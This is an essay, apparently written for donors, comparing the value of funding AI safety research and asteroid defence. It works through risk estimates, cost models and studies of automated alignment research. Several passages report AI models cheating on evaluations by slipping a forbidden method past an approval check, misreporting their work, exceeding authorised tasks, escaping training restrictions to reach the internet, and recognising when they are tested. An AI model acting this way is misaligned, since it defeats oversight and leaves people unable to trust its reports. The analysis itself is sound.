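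A further experiment came closer to what developers will eventually need, which is for one generation of AI to make the next one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability, only slightly below Opus 4.8's 158, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the model being improved is far more capable than the one improving it.

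The study suggests that people can reduce known faults cheaply when they can measure them. A donor should therefore shift some probability towards the lower costs in the threshold model for that part of the problem. Chen and colleagues limit the claim to faults of this kind. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they point out that some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

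They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it disguised a forbidden method to get it past the program that had to approve it. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

### Research that nobody can easily check

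A group at the UK's AI Security Institute had set out the main reason for caution three months earlier, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Raising a score on a public test is a crisp task, but judging from many such scores whether a new and more capable system is safe to use is a fuzzy one, and people may be systematically bad at it.

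Their worry applies even if the AI doesn't sabotage the research. Developers train AIs that do research to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI writing a secret test of whether a model is plotting against its users might name the file "scheming_test.py" and leave it where the model could read it, which a person would be very unlikely to do.

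A second problem is that many results may share one flaw. Suppose that five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared assumption makes all five fail, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Copies of the same AI, with the same training, are more likely to share assumptions than separate human teams are.

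Other sciences recover from mistakes like these. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes their mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. Automated research could therefore make people more confident without making them much safer. The argument doesn't show that this will happen. Bowkis and colleagues also describe ways to reduce the risk, such as breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check, but they think none is ready.

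### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

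The model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. This was an improvement, but it may also be part of the problem, because an assistant that works around every obstacle will sometimes work around a deliberate one. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits.

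This was a setback after an earlier improvement. OpenAI had simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as a model called Sol. So more capable models didn't consistently behave better or worse.

The setback was short, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention obstacles they knew about. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

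In another incident, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. The monitoring worked and the remedy was simple, but two and a half hours might be too long with a faster and more capable system.

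The shelved model is better evidence that problems keep appearing than that nobody can solve them, though people who already think AI safety is hopeless will probably see it as confirmation. OpenAI's tests caught the faults, and the company gave up a planned release because of them. At this stage, a workable safety process would look roughly like that. But people can still examine this system and switch it off. We can learn little from these results about a system that could hide its faults from the same tests.

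None of this evidence should change anyone's estimate very much. Suppose a donor thinks the problem is equally likely to be a close call or nearly impossible. The donor also thinks results like Chen's had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the first case and a 60 per cent chance in the second, since training might fix known faults in small models either way. The donor should then raise the chance of a close call from 50 to 60 per cent. Taking the shelved model into account would lower that figure a little. After both changes, the donor's estimate of the value of extra work would still be within a few tens of per cent of the original.

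### Reasons to think the problem nearly hopeless

Yudkowsky used a logistic curve to warn about projects with very poor odds, and he now thinks AI safety is one of them. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built with anything like present methods, and he wants governments to stop its development. If he is right, the problem belongs near the bottom of the earlier table, and funding technical research will almost certainly make no difference.

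Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give more general grounds for pessimism in *AI Safety*. They argue that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, such as those who write the rules or the code, and that this limits how reliable it can be. They also think that safety gets disproportionately harder as it approaches perfection, just as hitting a target a tenth of the size is more than ten times as hard, whereas a powerful system can do damage without aiming. They add that even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single period when danger is ahead could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

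These are good reasons to doubt that any fixed level of safety will be enough for ever. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But safety doesn't have to be perfect at any particular time if it keeps improving. If the yearly chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk can fall that quickly while AI grows more powerful, but an analogy with dartboards and general points about human error can't establish how fast it will fall.

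Pessimism doesn't make all research worthless either. Anthropic said that in its pessimistic scenarios, its job would be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, so that the world's institutions could act to stop the development of dangerous AI. Research on how systems fail would then be valuable precisely because nobody could fix the failures. A donor who shares Yudkowsky's view should probably stop paying for attempts at a technical solution, but still has reason to fund convincing demonstrations of danger and work on how governments could halt development.

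The value of showing that advanced AI cannot be made safe depends on whether anyone would act on it. If every developer would carry on regardless, the proof would not help.

### Should donors wait until AI can do the research?

If automated research costs $4 an hour and human research costs $150, a donor might do better to save the money until AI can work on the harder problems too. Early work can also address the wrong problems. Anthropic thought that many of the most serious concerns might arise only with systems near human level, and that people who theorise in advance can easily focus on problems that never appear.

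The deadline model seems at first to support waiting. In this model, it doesn't matter when donors spend their money, as long as they do so before the danger arrives. If AI will soon make research ten times cheaper, a dollar spent then will buy ten times as much. On this reasoning, a donor should wait unless there is more than a 90 per cent chance that the danger will arrive before research gets cheaper.

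But everyone else's money will buy ten times as much as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the danger may come early, when others have spent $2 billion and AI is not yet much help. Or it may come late, when others have spent $10 billion, nearly all of it on research that has become ten times cheaper. That $10 billion will have bought as much as $100 billion would today. With the same beliefs about cost as in the main example, an extra $10 million has these chances of deciding the outcome:

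| | Danger comes early | Danger comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Others' total, in today's research | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| Extra $10 million spent now | 0.036% | 0.0007% |
| Extra $10 million saved for cheaper research | 0 | 0.007% |

If the two dates are equally likely, spending now is about five times as good as waiting. Waiting is better only if the chance of an early danger is below about 15 per cent. A donor who waits does get more research for the same money, but only in a world where research is plentiful and one more contribution matters less.

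This result depends on $2 billion possibly being enough. Someone with good reason to think that no solution costs less than $5 billion should put a zero in the first column of the second row, and then waiting is ten times better. The result also depends on money being able to buy useful work at short notice now, which is doubtful if trained people are scarce.

Some people already rely heavily on cheap, AI-accelerated safety research arriving in time. For example, *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, predicts that if good enough safeguards exist when AI becomes broadly superhuman, it will probably be only because AI accelerated safety research shortly beforehand. It also warns that this period of faster research could end abruptly if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Donors who had saved everything for that period might have only months to spend it.

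Some work has to come before automated research in any case. Automated researchers need a test for each fault so that they have a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues expect people to go on choosing or building the tests. They also think the harder faults may appear only when a system works on its own for days, in which case each experiment would take much longer and safety research would fall behind research on making AI more capable. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, somebody also has to find out how to check automated research on fuzzy questions before anyone relies on it.

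So donors needn't treat all safety research alike. Paying people to improve scores on existing tests looks like poor value when a machine can already do that work for a fortieth of the price. Building better tests, and learning how to tell when an AI's research is wrong, are harder to postpone. Training new researchers may also be worth paying for early, since somebody will have to supervise the automated work.

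### Could safety work make things worse?

Some people think that safety work could do more harm than good. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, only postpone it until she is high enough to die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

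1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false. They don't extend it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

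The first premise is the obvious one to reject, but weakening it is not enough. Suppose that without safety work, an early failure kills 100,000 people. With safety work, there is a 50 per cent chance that no failure ever happens and a 50 per cent chance that a later one kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths is then 5 million with safety work and 100,000 without it. Safety work would need more than a 99 per cent chance of permanent success to reduce expected deaths.

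That calculation assumes that the early failure prevents the later one. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but a disaster that killed 100,000 people might not stop AI development. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that developers carry on without safety work until the larger disaster also happens. Doing no safety work then leads to 8.1 million deaths on average, and safety work is the better choice. On these figures, letting the smaller disaster happen is better only if it has more than about an even chance of preventing the larger one.

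Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this reply. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and a bystander can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack to succeed is the larger one on the town, but saving the village is plainly right. They accept that this case defeats their argument when the later attacks are certain to happen anyway. They answer that nothing about AI is that certain, and that an early disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one. That is possible, but allowing the early disaster would be a large sacrifice for a political reaction that nobody can predict.

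Another reply is that safety work could reduce the damage from a failure instead of postponing the failure, as a net below the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think that reducing the damage gets harder as AI becomes more powerful. They compare it to undoing a ripple in a pond, which is very hard even though starting one is easy. They concede that some measures can both postpone failure and reduce the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could grab one if she fell, so they allow that climbing with handles could be a great idea.

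The third premise is the most useful for a donor, because it is true of some projects and not of others. Work that makes a model more dependable also makes it easier to sell. The GPT-6.1 episode shows both effects. OpenAI's safety tests kept one model off the market, and within two months the company was selling a successor it described as its most capable for complex professional work. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, when it said it had to avoid letting safety research speed up the release of dangerous technology. It argued that the research was still necessary and that much of it was possible only with large models, a conclusion that also serves its interests as a company that builds them.

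The deadline model can be used to compare the harm with the benefit. Suppose the whole field spends $1 billion a year on safety. A donor's $10 million pays for just under four days of that work. If the project also makes AI more profitable and brings the danger forward by four days, others will have spent about $10 million less before it arrives, and the donor will have achieved nothing. If it brings the danger forward by a month, the donor will have done about eight times as much harm as good. A project that delayed the danger by a month would be worth over $80 million of research, even if it made no progress on a solution.

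## How do asteroid defence and AI safety compare when both are judged in the same way?

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill compared asteroid defence and AI safety by how many lives $100 saves on average. They counted everyone who would live in the future if humanity survived. Because that number is unknown, they used a main estimate of 10^24 people, a low estimate of 10^18, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth. For bednets, they counted only the near-term benefit.

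| Use of $100 | Lives saved, main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. They assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and thought $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. For detecting more asteroids over 10 km across, they used much the same inputs as Newberry: a $1.2 billion search, a 1 in 150 million chance of impact, a 1 per cent chance that an impact causes extinction, and a warning that removes a twentieth of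 that danger.

On these figures, $100 does over three million times as much good in AI safety as in further asteroid detection. The size of the future does not affect this ratio, because it multiplies both sides. AI safety is the harder problem by this measure, since a billion dollars removes only 1 per cent of the AI risk, compared with about 4 per cent of the asteroid risk. It still comes out ahead because Greaves and MacAskill put the risk from AI at 15 million times the risk from those asteroids.

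### How likely is either catastrophe?

The gap between AI and asteroids is much smaller in Toby Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours, which makes the AI risk 100,000 times as large.

Ord differs from Greaves and MacAskill far more about asteroids than about AI. His estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times theirs, but his estimate for asteroids is about 15,000 times theirs, partly because he includes comets and smaller asteroids. The chance that an asteroid or comet between 1 and 10 km across hits the Earth this century is roughly 1 in 60,000, so assuming that such an impact has a 6 per cent chance of permanently wrecking civilisation would give Ord's total. Greaves and MacAskill gave even the largest asteroids only a 1 per cent chance of causing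 extinction. Astronomers know fairly well how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody knows how well people would cope afterwards.

Ord explained his AI figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020). He gave about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that they will lose control of their future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures in his book are not objective or precise and are meant to show "the right order of magnitude".

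In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord later described some changes that lowered the risk from AI and others that raised it. He found it reassuring that language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they read, and that they don't by nature pursue goals in the world. But the largest companies had also begun to race one another, which tempts them to neglect safety. Developers have since turned language models into agents that do pursue goals, which weakens his second reason for reassurance.

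Other people's estimates of the existential risk from AI vary widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave about 0.4 per cent. Neither group has a track record on questions like this. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two.

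### The sceptical case

Many critics think AI's existential risk gets too much attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three arguments from the press as premises and conclusions, then tests them.

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, and draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for this. They thought ChatGPT explained the investment better, and noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accepted that there may be some trade-offs. But even if the argument were sound, it would be a reason to spend money on AI's present harms, not on asteroids.

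According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only when people are careless, malicious or bad at regulating it, and we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need for special work on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study superintelligence to learn which failings matter most, and that people may not be able to overcome them well enough. The argument is mostly about how to make AI safe, so a donor could accept it and still think that AI safety deserves more money than asteroid defence.

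The checkpoints argument is directly relevant to the probability. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would help much, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. Deciding not to build one is more promising, but every company and government able to build one would have to make that decision.

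To bring Ord's 10 per cent down to 1 in 10,000 while keeping his even chance that people build a superintelligence, a sceptic must put the chance of losing control of it, if they build one, at 1 in 5,000. If the chance of building one is only 5 per cent, the chance of losing control must be 1 in 500. Someone could reasonably hold either view, but both require a lot of confidence in humanity's ability to control something cleverer than itself.

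The philosopher Huw Price thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk when the whole species is at stake. This is a good reason to investigate the risk from AI, but the same limit applies to asteroids, so a donor can't use Price's principle to choose which to fund.

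Uncertainty about who is right also favours AI safety. A donor who thinks Ord's 10 per cent estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that there is otherwise no danger, should still put the risk at 0.1 per cent. That is 1,000 times Ord's figure for asteroids and comets.

### How much easier would asteroid defence have to be?

In the three-factor framework, asteroid defence is the better use of the next dollar if:

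asteroid tractability / AI tractability > (AI risk / asteroid risk) / (AI funding / asteroid funding)

Tractability here is the share of the risk that a 1 per cent increase in funding removes. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids. If AI safety gets between one and ten times as much money as asteroid defence, then asteroid defence has to be between 10,000 and 100,000 times as tractable to be the better use of extra money. If the risk from AI is only 1 in 10,000, asteroid defence has to be only 10 to 100 times as tractable.

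According to Greaves and MacAskill, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation concentrating on the dangers of superintelligence in 2020, and it was spending less than $30 million a year on them. NASA alone was spending about $170 million a year on asteroid defence by 2022, so the ratio of AI safety spending to asteroid defence spending could then have been well below one. Spending on AI safety has grown a great deal since, and the total now depends mostly on how much of AI companies' own work is counted. The table therefore compares three possible totals with NASA's $170 million, and keeps Ord's figure for asteroids and comets. Each entry shows how many times more tractable than AI safety asteroid defence must be to take priority.

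| Chance of an AI catastrophe | AI safety gets $170 million a year | $1 billion | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 100,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 5% (lower survey median) | 50,000 | 8,500 | 850 |
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 3,800 | 650 | 65 |
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1,000 | 170 | 17 |
| 0.01% (a firm sceptic) | 100 | 17 | 1.7 |

Ten of the fifteen gaps are wider than the hundredfold range that Kwa thought covered most problems. But whether that range covers AI safety is part of the dispute, so estimating the tractability of asteroid defence and AI safety separately is more informative.

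The benefit of extra spending on asteroid defence has a rough upper limit. One per cent of NASA's spending on it is $1.7 million, which would pay for about 0.14 per cent of the $1.2 billion search. If finding an asteroid were always enough to stop it, that money would remove about 0.14 per cent of the remaining risk. The true share is probably much smaller, because an asteroid survey does little about comets, and Wiblin and colleagues report that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. People would have to rely on shelters and stored food to survive an asteroid of that size.

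Suppose AI safety gets $1 billion a year, so that 1 per cent more is $10 million. On Ord's figures, asteroid defence is the better use of the money only if $10 million spent on AI safety removes less than one 12-millionth of the AI risk. In the earlier model with a deadline, $10 million had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of deciding whether the problem was solved in time. Even if that estimate were several hundred times too high, AI safety would still be the better use. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1 in 10,000, however, the $10 million has to remove about one 12,000th of the risk to match asteroid defence. That is close to the model's estimate, so the two causes are about equal.

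The result therefore depends mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe is and on whether safety work does any good. A tenfold error in the funding estimate matters less, because people disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of a thousand. But the chance of catastrophe and the effectiveness of safety work aren't independent. If nobody could control a superintelligence, the risk would be highest and extra work would achieve the least.

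### Disasters that fall short of extinction

The break-even calculation leaves out impacts that would kill many people without threatening humanity's survival. Newberry's catastrophe case implies about 16,000 expected deaths this century from the remaining asteroids between 1 and 10 km across. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 implies another 8,000, counting only people alive today. Including the smaller disasters therefore roughly triples the expected deaths from asteroids.

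On the same basis, Ord's 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI comes to 800 million expected deaths, and the sceptic's 1 in 10,000 chance comes to 800,000. Counting smaller asteroid impacts reduces AI's lead from a factor of 100,000 to about 33,000 on Ord's estimate, and from 100 to about 33 on the sceptic's. A reduction of that size could change the result of a close comparison, but it makes little difference to Ord's. If future generations count, the smaller impacts hardly matter.

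The sum also leaves out AI disasters that fall short of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe how researchers easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. A comparison that includes smaller asteroid impacts but not smaller AI disasters will favour asteroid defence simply because its figures are easier to calculate.

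### Jones's model of what society should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made a case for spending on AI risk that doesn't count benefits to future generations. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also points to Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

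In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Spending lowers the risk like this:

risk = part that no spending can remove + removable part × e^(−a × spending)

Each further dollar removes the same share of the remaining removable risk, and a higher value of *a* means that this share is larger. Jones starts with a risk of 1 per cent, half of it removable. He expresses effectiveness as the share of the removable half that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on reducing the risk. Society should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the lives that the dollar would save on average if it went towards reducing the risk.

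| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 15% or less | 0 | 1% |

The last row follows from Jones's equations, although he doesn't list it. When money is very effective, society can spend a little less because it gets most of the benefit sooner. As effectiveness falls further, the best level of spending drops quickly and then reaches zero. Difficulty can rule out a whole programme in this model, but not in the logarithmic one, because Jones's curve has no cheap early successes.

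Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99 per cent. It was best to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in 65 per cent of the runs and nothing in 33 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. When he gave some weight to a future population as large as the present one, spending at least 1 per cent was best in 84 per cent of the runs.

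These percentages depend on the ranges that Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65 per cent chance that such spending is right. He treated every level of effectiveness up to 99 per cent as equally likely, which leaves only about a 15 per cent chance that effectiveness is too low to justify any spending. Someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, might instead spread effectiveness evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 per cent. With the other inputs at their starting values, the best spending would then be zero about 73 per cent of the time.

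The size of the risk matters just as much. If it is 0.1 per cent, as Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assumed, and everything else stays at its starting value, the best amount to spend in Jones's model is zero. Greaves and MacAskill thought AI safety excellent value at the same level of risk, even on their restricted estimate of the future, but they count future lives, which Jones leaves out, and assume that money reduces the risk far more effectively. At the point where Jones's society stops spending, 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $290 billion, would remove less than a tenth of a per cent of the total risk, whereas Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion to remove 1 per cent of it.

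Both could be right about different sums of money. The best few billion dollars' worth of projects might be very effective even if a programme costing hundreds of billions would be mostly waste. Jones's model uses a single curve for the whole economy, which can't show this difference, so an optimal spend of zero in the model is weak evidence against a small, well-chosen programme. His result is most useful to governments deciding whether to spend on a scale nobody has tried yet.

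Jones notes that the same method could be used for asteroids. At his value of life, avoiding a 1 in 1,000,000 risk is worth $10 a person, or about $3.4 billion for the United States. If a $1.2 billion search removed all of that risk, the American government could justify it without counting anyone abroad or in the future. If the search removed only a twentieth of the risk, the benefit would be about $170 million, and the government would have to justify most of the cost by the smaller impacts.

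### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Astronomical estimates of that value usually assume that if humanity survives this century, it will have a very long future. But people who think this century is very dangerous may have reason to expect the next ones to be dangerous too.

Suppose that every century carries the same risk, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future, given that humanity survives this century, is then v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so:

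gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century of human life, however high the risk is. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now but less future to expect afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at 1 in 6. If every century carried that risk and 10 billion people lived in each, the future would hold about 60 billion lives on average, far below even the restricted estimate of 10^14. With that figure, Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions imply that AI safety costs about $1,700 per life saved, still less than the $4,000 they give for bednets. Finding the last asteroids over 10 km across would cost about $6 billion per life saved. The case for asteroid detection would then depend on smaller impacts, where saving the next life costs about $1.5 million. AI safety would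 save about 900 times as many lives per dollar as asteroid defence, down from over three million times as many.

Thorstad's objection therefore greatly changes the size of the lead but does not reverse it. It does more to weaken the claim that AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. If $1 billion removes only 0.3 per cent of the AI risk instead of 1 per cent, saving each life costs about $5,600, and bednets save lives for less.

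Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay this high. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he argued that such a dangerous period can last only a few centuries, because humanity will either destroy its prospects or learn to control the risks. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect a lasting fall. But the objection applies in full only if a donor is very sure that no lasting fall will happen. Even a 10 per cent chance that humanity becomes safe and goes on to have 10^14 lives makes the expected number of future lives over 160 times as large as 60 billion.

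### Do the two fields compete?

Much of the money for asteroid defence couldn't go to AI safety. Congress gives it to NASA, and if Congress cut the telescope budget, it would be unlikely to give the savings to AI researchers. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest different organisations for each field: the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation for asteroid defence, and university centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and teams inside AI companies for AI safety. Most of the skills differ too, and an astronomer who is excellent at detecting asteroids may have little to offer an AI laboratory.

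So a ratio of 17,000 is no reason for NASA to stop looking for asteroids. The comparison matters to the few people who could choose either cause, such as a student who hasn't specialised or a foundation that will consider any cause. Open Philanthropy was in that position when it reviewed asteroid detection in 2013. For such a foundation, work on pandemics may be a closer rival to AI safety than asteroid detection is. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, preparing for pandemics does nearly 700 times as much good per dollar as further asteroid detection, though they based that estimate on a broad and expensive improvement to health systems that wasn't designed to prevent extinction.

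### Kent's criticism of the asteroid test

People have also used the risk from asteroids as a standard for how much man-made risk is acceptable. Around 2000, some critics worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Some of those involved in the decision about the collider discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction would be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year.

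The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), asking why one risk, however high, should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how few that is by comparison. He also noted that people can do something about asteroids, so they don't simply have to accept the natural risk. He granted that many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

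Kent preferred to start from the harm. One published upper limit on the risk that the collider would kill everyone was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With 6 billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 120 deaths on average, and Kent thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He argued, by comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 10^15 per year.

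AI fails even the lenient test, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe this century is about 1 in a million per year, or 1,000 times the asteroid limit. Kent's criticism would still matter if the risk from AI turned out to be smaller than the risk from asteroids. A donor might then have good reason to fund asteroid defence first, but AI developers would still have no right to impose the risk on everyone else.

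Later asteroid surveys provide another argument for Kent's view. If the test uses the current estimate for 10 km asteroids, the surveys have made its limit on man-made risks about a hundred times stricter, even though colliders and computers have not become more dangerous. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the same test would allow enormous new man-made risks.
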